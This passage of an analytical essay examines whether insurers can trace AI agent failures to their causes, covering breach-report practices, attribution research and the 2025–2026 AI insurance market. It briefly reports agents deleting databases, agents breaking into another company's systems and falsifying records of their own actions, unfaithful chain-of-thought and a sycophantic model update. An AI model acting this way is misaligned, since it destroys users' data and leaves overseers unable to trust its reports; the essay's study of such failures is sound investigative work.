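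A few insurers have tried harder to get information. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the client gave in. Another had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over everything their investigators wrote, but was not yet pressing them to accept it. A third waited until it had paid the claim before asking what went wrong, hoping that customers would then speak freely. Many of them stayed guarded, even though they risked being refused renewal.

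### Why the prospect of a lawsuit makes this worse

One lawyer said they produced no report if a lawsuit was likely, because claimants would fight hard to get one and it was easier to tell them none existed. Another said they would ask for a full report only when the breach had not affected anyone outside the company.

They were mostly worried about lawsuits against the breached company. In a recovery suit, that company's insurer sues a supplier, so the interviews don't directly show how such a suit would affect an investigation. But it would probably encourage the same habit in both the breached company and the supplier.

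If insurers sued AI developers whenever an agent deleted a customer's database, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to keep its engineers from writing down why the model did it. That would be a serious loss, because nobody else can examine the model as closely. The customer's lawyers would have to be careful too, because the developer could demand any document in which investigators blamed the customer's use of a password that gave too much access. A lawyer who expected a suit might ask investigators to report the password problem by phone instead of in writing.

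Suing to recover losses also gives an insurer some reason to want written evidence. It has to prove its case, so it would want its investigators to document the developer's mistakes carefully. Their file would probably contain plenty of detail about the developer's failings and very little about the retailer's.

Privilege does not hide the underlying facts either. Claimants can still obtain event logs and network diagrams, and an insurer could pay its own expert to analyze them. In the Blackbaud case, the insurers even cited the supplier's forensic report. But some evidence on a computer system disappears quickly, and one investigator warned that it may be gone by the time a lawyer has approved a request for it.

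Insurers might not have to sue very often to have this effect. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and relatively few lawsuits reach discovery, yet lawyers still plan for the worst. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation, that stressing the danger helps specialist law firms stay in charge of a profitable business.

The payment card industry gets around the problem by requiring a company that loses card data to let an approved investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for the card industry and another for its lawyers. It accepted that claimants could see the first, but successfully kept the second private. An AI insurer could likewise make a written incident report a condition of cover, although it would have little power over a developer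 that was not its customer.

Schwarcz and colleagues would rather change the law to give stronger protection to the work a company does in response to a breach, so that claimants could not use it in court. In return, the company would have to publish certain standard facts about the breach, which regulators and claimants could use. Woods and colleagues also mention government-funded investigations like those that follow plane crashes. They suggest that insurers start asking for reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to end in court.

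### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews are a good way to learn how a practice works and why people follow it. Lawyers, investigators and insurers described much the same process, and many of the lawyers admitted to discouraging reports. After the first 29 interviews, the researchers presented 12 general claims at an online workshop with 61 viewers so that participants could correct them. They dropped one claim, that companies often replace their forensic firm partway through an investigation, because several practitioners said this was rare.

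The interviews are much less reliable on how common each practice is. The 5% figure for formal reports, for example, is one investigator's estimate. The researchers did not track how many people declined to be interviewed, and those who agreed had an interest in blaming other professions. Many of the interviews also took place within two years of the Capital One ruling, when lawyers may have been unusually nervous. The basic arrangement has lasted, however. In 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response* still advised companies to consider hiring investigators through a lawyer under a three-party agreement.

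The people interviewed disagreed about whether the lack of written reports leads to more breaches. Investigators said that a company's technical staff need a document to get funding for improvements and to check their progress later. Most lawyers thought that companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice, and some dismissed written reports as boilerplate or a sales pitch. It seems unlikely that a company can carry out a long list of technical fixes from memory, but nobody, including the researchers, has measured how much the lack of a written report affects the number of breaches.

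### The case that AI insurance will go the same way

Two of the researchers, Schwarcz and Wolff, have since applied these findings to AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers will do little to make AI safer, because insurers will face the same problems they failed to overcome in cybersecurity.

One problem is that there is little useful data on past AI failures, which companies seldom have to report. Cyber insurers had similar trouble in 2019 and 2020, when an unexpected surge in ransomware claims led them to double or triple many customers' premiums.

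Insurers also struggle to check how well a customer protects itself, and most rely on long questionnaires. A company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers are unreliable, most cyber insurers set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. A company that spends heavily on security may pay about as much as a careless competitor. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems will be even harder to assess.

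Legal privilege makes both problems worse. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note that insurers' claims data doesn't always show which safeguards a company had when it was breached. The lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes don't want anyone to record this. An insurer can't tell whether a safeguard works without knowing which of the breached companies were using it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to end up helping customers limit their liability without reducing the risk of harm.

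They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to analyze. They also accept that many AI failures are accidents, whereas cyberattacks involve opponents who adapt. Past AI failures should therefore be a better guide to future ones, though probably not for long if the technology keeps changing. They would prefer rules that make companies test their AI systems and report failures. The United States hoped for years that insurers would gather data on cyber incidents, and did not pass a law to collect reports from critical industries until 2022.

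Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, do not regard cyber insurance as a bad precedent. They expect AI insurance to develop in much the same way and point out that cyber insurance is now a thriving $16.6 billion business in the United States. This does not contradict Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurance market can grow and make money without insurers learning how to prevent losses.

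### What cyber insurers did learn

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) replies more directly that cyber insurers no longer depend only on annual questionnaires. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from large cloud providers. Insurers also broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches computers for signs of an attack). The paper adds that with AI, insurers can learn without waiting for losses, because testers can try, at little cost, to make a live system fail.

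Trout also defends crude pricing. He argues that if premiums rise with how much a company uses AI, they discourage reckless expansion even when the insurer can't judge how careful the company is. But he agrees that lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes prevented companies from learning from a breach, and he thinks only public policy changes, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability, can solve this.

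Multi-factor authentication is probably the insurers' best-known success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says their nervousness about cyber risk helped make it standard. But security experts had recommended it for years before insurers demanded it. As with the fuel tanks in Michigan, insurers gave customers a reason to adopt a precaution that others had already worked out.

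The insurers' financial results might show whether their requirements work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the loss ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, which are the share of premiums spent on claims and legal defense. Over eight years, the best quarter of these groups had loss ratios that averaged 29% below the market's. The paper attributes part of this gap to better security among their customers, because it holds that accurate pricing alone could not explain it. That may be right, but some insurers will do better than others in any year through luck, and an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. The gap would be stronger evidence that the requirements work if the same insurers had lower loss ratios every year and their customers had fewer breaches than similar companies insured elsewhere.

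### Which security measures go with fewer claims

The most detailed evidence comes from the broker Marsh McLennan. Its paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with American cyber claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims included reported incidents that did not lead to an insured loss. For each security measure, the paper divided the probability of an incident among companies without the measure by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

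| Security measure | Ratio | Companies using it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Multi-factor authentication did less well than its reputation suggests. Companies that required it for remote access, administrators and sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44. When the analysts looked at the requirement for administrators separately, the ratio was only 0.85, which means companies that had it were slightly more likely to report an incident. A second login step is unlikely to cause breaches, so these companies probably differed in other ways. Perhaps they were larger or more attractive to hackers.

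The same doubt applies to the high scores. The analysts considered each measure by itself, although companies that adopt one tend to adopt others. A company that enforces secure settings automatically probably has a competent security team, so the ratio for those settings also reflects everything else that the team does. Oddly, fixing critical flaws quickly had a lower ratio than fixing less serious ones quickly, perhaps because only the most diligent companies get to the less serious flaws within a week.

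The top score is also sensitive to a few incidents, because only 4% of companies lacked hardening. Suppose there were 1,000 companies, and 2% of the 960 with hardening had an incident. If four of the 40 without hardening had one, the ratio of the two groups' incident rates would be 5. With two incidents it would be 2.5, and with six it would be 7.5.

Marsh McLennan also has a conflict of interest. It sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it benefits when clients worry about their defenses and spend money on them. But its analysts ranked hardening above endpoint detection, multi-factor authentication and control of administrator rights, which most insurers had been emphasizing, so they did not simply confirm the industry's existing advice.

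Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) summarizes a later analysis that found smaller differences. Companies were 10% less likely to have a breach for each additional 25% of their computers covered by endpoint detection. Companies whose multi-factor authentication could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker versions. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. It is surprising that rehearsals would prevent breaches, since they mainly prepare people for what to do afterward. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages good habits in general, but it could equally be that careful companies are more likely to rehearse.

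These results are still useful because they suggest which security measures to test in experiments. They also did not depend on recovery suits. Clients had described their security in questionnaires, so the analysts did not need forensic reports to know which measures each client used. Schwarcz and colleagues likewise found little evidence that worries about confidentiality stop companies from assessing their security before a breach.

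An AI insurer could use the same method to compare retailers that require human approval for deletions with those that don't. Although it would need many retailers with similar systems, it could do this without suing anyone or waiting for lawyers to release a report.

Pooling claims from several insurers would help with the small numbers. NetDiligence, for example, publishes studies of cyber claims, which Schwarcz and colleagues use to show that ransomware victims lose more from disrupted business than from lawsuits. Such studies are useful for estimating costs, but they can't be used to identify the cause of a breach if none of the insurers recorded it.

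Insurers may be able to learn more from the records they already have. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) used a language model to read the written descriptions in cyber claims from 2020 to 2024. The model linked more than 5,000 claims to over 150 events that had each affected several policyholders. Researchers checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four mistakes. They found none among 300 claims that the model had treated as isolated incidents. A short description is often enough to identify which event a claim belongs to. But the model would need more technical detail to explain why a supplier's system failed or why an agent deleted a database, and breach lawyers prefer to hear those details over the phone.

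## Experiments in tracing AI failures to their causes

An investigator who suspects that a coffee maker started a fire can take apart the burnt thermostat and test an identical machine. When an AI agent deletes a retailer's order database, there is no damaged part to examine, because the agent's model runs on the developer's servers and works the same as before. The insurer's expert has to rely on records of what the agent did and on attempts to reproduce the deletion.

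The cause could lie in the retailer's setup, such as the password that granted too much access, in the model's behavior, or in the training that produced that behavior. Researchers ran many relevant experiments in 2025 and 2026, but none seems to have come from a recovery suit or involved an insurer.

### What the expert would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the evidence that helps to explain an agent's failure. For the retailer, it would include:

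- the exact version of the model and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words
- the text the model received, including its standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and anything it read along the way
- the model's written reasoning and its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other programs, along with the replies
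- logs from the scaffolding, the software that passes text between the model and its tools
- the agent's permissions, and the state of the database before and after the deletion

No single party is likely to hold all of this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares what different investigators can access. A business that uses another company's model has its own logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but not the training data or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). A regulator who arrives afterwards may see only inputs and outputs. The retailer's insurer would start with roughly the same access as the retailer, since policies normally require the customer to cooperate with an investigation.

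Some of the evidence doesn't last. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. If a recovery team starts work months after the claim, the developer's copies might be gone, and the case would then depend on what the retailer had saved. The agent may also have destroyed some of the evidence. At PocketOS the backups disappeared along with the databases, and without a backup an expert can't restore the system to its state just before the deletion.

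The exact model can also become unavailable, because companies sometimes update hosted models silently. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) warns of this and used a fixed version wherever the company offered one. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, how an outsider could verify which version was running on a given day is an unsolved problem. Open-weight models avoid this difficulty because anyone can download them, so the expert can keep an exact copy.

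### Replaying the deletion

To test a suspected cause, the expert rebuilds the retailer's system on an isolated computer, restores the order database as it was just before the deletion, and gives the agent the same instruction. The expert repeats this 1,000 times and counts the deletions, then changes only one thing and runs the agent another 1,000 times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

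| Change | Runs in which the agent tries to delete the live database | Runs in which it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Password that works only on test records | 60 | 0 |
| Instruction that names the test records | 25 | 25 |
| Another developer's model | 10 | 10 |

Every change reduces deletions, so the password, the wording of the instruction and the model all contributed, but the counts don't determine how to divide the blame among them. With the narrow password, the agent is still just as likely to attempt the deletion, which an expert who counted only successful deletions would miss.

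The clearer instruction cuts deletions from 60 to 25. If clearer wording never causes a deletion, it would have prevented 35 of every 60 deletions, or 58%. That narrowly meets a civil court's standard of "more likely than not", but nobody could say whether the retailer's loss was one of the 35.

Small experiments could mislead. With only 200 runs of each version, the expert would expect about 12 deletions from one and five from the other, a gap that could well be due to chance. If the agent deletes the database once in 1,000 runs, the expert needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one deletion. The experiments do produce a failure rate, which claim files alone can't provide, but it applies only to this retailer's system.

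The runs with no change are essential because the retailer's agent leaves the live database alone in 94% of runs. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version and lets the agent carry on. The step counts as responsible if any of several corrections prevents the failure. That works for an agent that fails every time, but with the retailer's agent, almost any change, even an irrelevant one, would seem to prevent the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead compares the range of outcomes over many reruns, which suits occasional failures better.

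Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame a failure on something in an agent's history without rerunning the agent with that thing changed. Few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used language models to review 41 papers on agent failures and found only one to three that restored a working system partway through a task and let the same agent continue.

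Tracing AI failures to their causes can be worth the effort. In the ChainSWE experiment, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers gave them a correct copy of the program each time, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show how a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. They took a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, saved it at 24 points, and resumed it several times from each. The resumed runs always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring it removed every difference.

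The task ended the same way in all 24 cases, and the experiment used no AI model, so it doesn't show that such a slip would change an agent's behavior. Still, a developer's lawyer could fairly ask whether the insurer's expert had compared the replay with the original run or only with other replays.

### How much identical runs vary

Setting a model's temperature to zero should make it pick the most likely word every time, but the output can still vary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) explains that chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and that a provider may send the same request to different hardware. One changed word near the start of a long answer can alter everything after it. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in that study, did not accept a temperature setting.

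Average scores barely change when a test is repeated. *MemCode* (2026) put the same 1,540 questions to a system six times, and the best and worst totals differed by 13 questions. Long tasks are less predictable. *ARIA* (2026) had an agent test car infotainment systems in six scenarios, each run five times, and three scenarios gave the same result every time. Scenarios that needed one to three steps were stable, while those that needed more than seven were not, mostly because some runs broke down before reaching a verdict. Six scenarios is a small sample, but it makes sense that each extra step adds another chance for runs to diverge.

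The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as the final result. For example, a backup would save the retailer's data only if the agent made it before deleting the database. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) recommends that tests of clinical agents measure both the order of actions and the final result over repeated runs.

This kind of variation is a bigger problem for a lawyer than for an underwriter, because nobody can promise a court that a rerun will repeat the retailer's accident, but an underwriter can still estimate how often such accidents happen.

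### Finding the faulty step in a log

Often nobody can rerun the system, so people look for the cause of a failure by reading the log or asking a model to read it. Researchers can measure how well models do this with the Who&When dataset, published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the agent and the step that caused the failure. That step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

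In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent retrieved a ranking of films, and another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with a second ranking. The mistake became visible only in the final answer, when the team of agents reported five shared films instead of six.

In tests by Deng and colleagues on Who&When, a model that read the whole log and named the step that caused the failure was right about 15% to 18% of the time. Their own method, which first maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, was right 52.7% of the time. It also does well on *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built that dataset by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected long runs that had failed without a planted error.

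| Dataset | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Errors | Best method's accuracy on the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Planted | 80.3% (on 300 text runs) |
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Natural | 52.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | Natural | 24.1% |

The scores come from different methods and models, and the datasets don't all count steps the same way. But Zhang and colleagues also ran five older methods with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Those methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs and 3% to 13% of the long ones. A retailer's agent that deletes something after hours of work would probably be closer to the long runs.

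Planted errors can be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent called ALFAgent played text games. A simple program that scored each step's wording by itself found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In one run, the agent declared a book ready to be placed before it had found the book, a mistake that should require looking back at earlier steps to recognize.

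On another dataset, a similar program found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural errors came mostly from different kinds of task than the planted ones, which may explain part of the gap. An insurer choosing a diagnostic tool should still ask how well it finds errors that nobody planted.

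Finding the step where an error occurred also doesn't explain what went wrong. On Who&When Pro, the method that found the right step 80.3% of the time identified the right type of error, such as a hallucination or a badly formed command, in at most 41% of runs.

### When people disagree about the cause

Human experts often disagree as well. When two people annotated the same long run for Zhang and colleagues, they blamed the same agent 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time, and the steps they chose were more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. For shorter customer-service tasks, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on the step. Opposing experts in a lawsuit over a long, complicated run could therefore reach different conclusions in good faith.

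Tracing a failure is difficult partly because researchers define "cause" differently. Suppose one agent plans the deletion and a second agent, which is supposed to check the plan, approves it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because it made the earliest mistake that nobody corrected. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the second, because the run could still have been saved until the check failed. If the agents came from different companies, which company the insurer sues could depend on the definition.

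Chen and colleagues also tested how much better records help. They collected 220 failures with complete logs, including everything each agent had read. A model with the full logs identified the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the exact step 30.3% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun parts of the system, in addition to reading the full logs, raised accuracy on the step only from 30.3% to 33.3%. So an insurer may gain more by requiring customers to keep complete logs than by buying a better tool to analyze incomplete ones.

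Broader questions about cause are easier to answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a coding failure. With access to a working copy of the code, its best version agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.833 against 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Such defects are fairly common. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), researchers set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure.

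### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and models that diagnose failures rely on it heavily. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from ALFAgent's logs, the accuracy of three such models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its decision, though. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers put a hint into a question, and models frequently gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Models also sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Their reasoning tends to be more trustworthy when they need it to solve the problem.

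*Position* (2026), a paper on making models' explanations match their behavior, describes a way to check an explanation. Researchers change the factor the model called decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. Suppose the retailer's agent wrote that it mistook the order table for test data because the table's name began with "tmp". The expert can rename the table and run the agent another 1,000 times. If the agent deletes the table just as often, the name probably wasn't the reason.

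The right remedy depends on why the agent acted badly, which the action alone doesn't show. A clearer name may be enough if the agent made an honest mistake, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model deliberately working against its developer would get around a simple filter.

Investigators can't always trust the logs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied agents at OpenAI that had broken into another company's systems. Some had falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

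### From behavior to training

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find which training examples led a model to behave as it does. The most direct test is to remove some examples, train the model again and see what changes. Repeatedly retraining a large commercial model is far too expensive, so researchers approximate the results.

Some attribution methods work fairly well. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between its estimates and the results of retraining models from scratch. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard causal calculation was intractable at its model's scale, so the researchers looked for training passages that resembled the output instead. A training document about deleting old records might resemble what the retailer's agent did without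 having influenced it.

Attribution may be harder still for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model a new behavior, then tested whether attribution methods could find the practice attempts responsible. One crude method ranked training steps by how strongly they pushed on the model's weights, without considering the behavior. It did more than four times better than chance and, in two of three repetitions, matched or beat the best method designed for the purpose. Much of what looks like successful attribution may therefore come from something other than tracing the behavior to its cause.

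*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. Both sides in a lawsuit would be tempted to do this.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also search the model's internal activity for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "test data". To show that one of these patterns caused the deletion, they would have to alter it and see whether the agent behaved differently. An insurer could hire someone to do this with an open-weight model, but would need the developer's help with most commercial models.

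Even developers can struggle to explain what training has done. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause it.

Outside investigators need time as well as access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. They learned a great deal about what the agents had done and the reasons the agents had written down, but their work did not cover earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs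 reinforced the behavior, which could take weeks or months.

### How far an insurer could get

An insurer can do the most at the level of the retailer's setup. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example of a fault it could find there. An agent processes invoices using an outdated file that sets the limit for routine payments at $50,000 instead of $25,000, so it sends a $45,000 invoice through without the required review. The insurer needs only the customer's files and a copy of the system to correct the limit, run the agent again and confirm that the invoice goes to the right department.

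The insurer can investigate some of the model's behavior without discovery. If the developer still offers the same version, the expert can pay for access like any other customer, measure how often the agent attempts the deletion, and try other models in the same system. The insurer would need discovery to learn whether the developer had changed the model since the accident, whether the developer's own tests had shown the same behavior, and how it had responded.

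Discovery could also produce the developer's training records and its engineers' theories about the cause. A theory in an internal email might help win a case, but it would be weak evidence of how training caused the behavior. Even the developer often can't settle that question with today's methods.

Recovery is difficult because the insurer's own tests work best on its customer's mistakes, and it cannot sue over those. It has to rely on the developer for much of the evidence it would use in a suit against that company.

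### Whether a finding outlasts the model

A password that works only on test records will protect the order database whichever model the retailer uses next, but the failure rate of 60 in 1,000 describes only one model in one system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which giving agents false records of past cooperation raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% in one model but had less effect on weaker ones. Similarly, a clearer instruction that more than halves deletions by the current model might not help the next one, or the next one might not need it.

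The test can stay useful after its result is out of date. Once the expert has built a copy of the retailer's system, running another 1,000 trials on a new model should cost much less than the first investigation did. An insurer could repeat the test at every model release and tell its customers which versions to avoid. Certification tests sold with insurance are meant to do something similar. The insurer would have to update the copy as the retailer's software changed.

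A finding about training might remain true for several releases because developers tend to reuse data and methods, but such findings are the hardest to get.

Lawsuits are slow by comparison. If a case took as long as Blackbaud's, the developer might retire the model that deleted the database before discovery began. An expert who wants to test that model should do so before the suit is filed.

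## The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

An insurer will pay an expert to test the retailer's agent only if it has to pay for what the agent did. In 2025 and 2026, many insurers were rewriting their policies to exclude AI failures. A smaller group began selling cover for these failures, and some of these insurers test AI systems before insuring them.

### Policies that exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. A cyber policy might cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a professional liability policy might cover a software error, but customers couldn't be sure. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

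Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure people or damage property. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, all three define generative AI to include any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. The retailer's agent clearly meets this definition.

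The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third is for policies that cover only products and completed work. None of them changes who pays for the retailer's deleted database, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a policyholder's own losses. But if the retailer's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured the customer, the retailer would have to pay under the broad form but not under the narrow one.

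Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer who handles insurance disputes reports seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. These requests show interest, but they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has gone further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its "absolute" exclusion, which applies to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. The exclusion also extends to any demand or legal requirement to investigate AI risks, according to Policyholder Pulse. A company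 might therefore have no coverage when a regulator orders it to find out what went wrong. Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, reports that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also drafted restrictions.

These exclusions remove the financial reason for a recovery suit and change what the insurer wants to know. If the customer with the cleaning products sues, the insurer needs to show that a generative AI system wrote the advice. That may be enough to deny the claim, because American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. The insurer would have no reason to ask why the chatbot gave such advice, or whether it often does.

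Exclusions might still help in the long run if they push AI losses toward specialists. Suppose 40 retailers lose data through their AI agents in one year, and 20 general insurers cover two of them each. None of those insurers is likely to notice a pattern. A specialist that covered all 40 could compare the cases, and it would have 20 times as much at stake as each general insurer in a suit against a developer whose model was involved in all of them.

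### Cover for AI failures

National Law Review expects that specialized AI policies may soon become normal. It mentions Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's insurance market in London. Hartford Steam Boiler, the old boiler insurer, now sells AI cover. Another start-up, Testudo, focuses on lawsuits over generative AI.

Armilla and Munich Re both offer cover against an AI system performing worse than expected. Suppose a support chatbot answers 95% of a set of test questions correctly when the policy begins, and the insurer pays if its accuracy later falls below 90%. Nobody has to prove that the developer was careless, but the insurer needs an accurate measurement. With 100 test questions, a measured score of 95% could easily be off by four percentage points, so a fall to 90% might be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is a little over one point.

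Unlike a suit over one accident, this kind of insurance gives the insurer a direct reason to measure how often an AI system fails. It gives the insurer little reason to find out why accuracy fell, since the payment is the same whether the developer changed the model or customers started asking harder questions. Neither company appears to publish its customers' test results or to have shown that systems with better scores produce fewer claims.

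The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has said the most about its tests. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and its standard for AI agents is called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars, and that AI needs something similar.

A company that wants a certificate first works with AIUC to fix any gaps in its safeguards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC then attacks the working system to see whether it will make things up, leak data, use its tools unsafely, produce harmful content or obey malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence, including the company's policies. AIUC repeats the attacks every quarter, which should help when a model changes after it has passed.

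ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance this way. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use. According to AI News, ElevenLabs' platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories before the company got the policy.

That is about 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all of them, its true failure rate under the same kind of attack could still be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. An agent that took 10,000 such calls a day could then fail 70 times a day. Its failure rate in normal use would probably be much lower, because most callers aren't trying to break the system. But an insurer needs to know that rate to set a fair price, and nobody can work it out from the tests alone.

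Insurance data could eventually show whether certification reduces claims, but it would take many claims. Suppose that 4% of companies with uncertified agents have a claim each year and that certification cuts this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single year, an insurer would need about 1,100 companies in each group. An insurer that covers only certified agents would have no uncertified group, but it could check whether the agents that did worst in its tests later caused the most claims. AIUC does not appear to have published such a comparison, and its product is so new that it may not yet have enough claims to make one.

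AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification picks its own auditor from an approved group, and those auditors compete for repeat business. Like the fire insurers behind the early Underwriters Laboratories, AIUC has an interest in catching bad products to the extent that it shares the cost of claims. It has less interest in strict tests if other insurers pay most of that cost while it earns fees from certificates and policies.

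Outside bodies may provide some protection. The British standards organization BSI, for example, advertises its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as a combination of adversarial tests and a structured audit. The public mainly sees a badge, which certified companies can display on the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. A retailer can use the badge when choosing an agent, but a rival developer would learn little from it about which attacks worked and what stopped them.

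Cover such as ElevenLabs' also changes whom the insurer can sue. If a retailer's own insurer pays for an agent's failure, the obvious defendant is the agent's maker. An insurer can't sue its own policyholder, so if the maker bought the insurance, the insurer can't sue the maker, but it could still sue another company whose model or software the agent relied on.

### The missing recovery suits

As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly sued an AI developer to recover losses from an AI failure. Insurers may have pursued claims privately, by sending a demand letter and settling or by beginning a private arbitration. It is also too early to expect many suits, because insurers have only recently begun to sell AI policies and recovery suits can take years to file. Travelers, for example, sued Blackbaud more than two years after learning of Blackbaud's breach.

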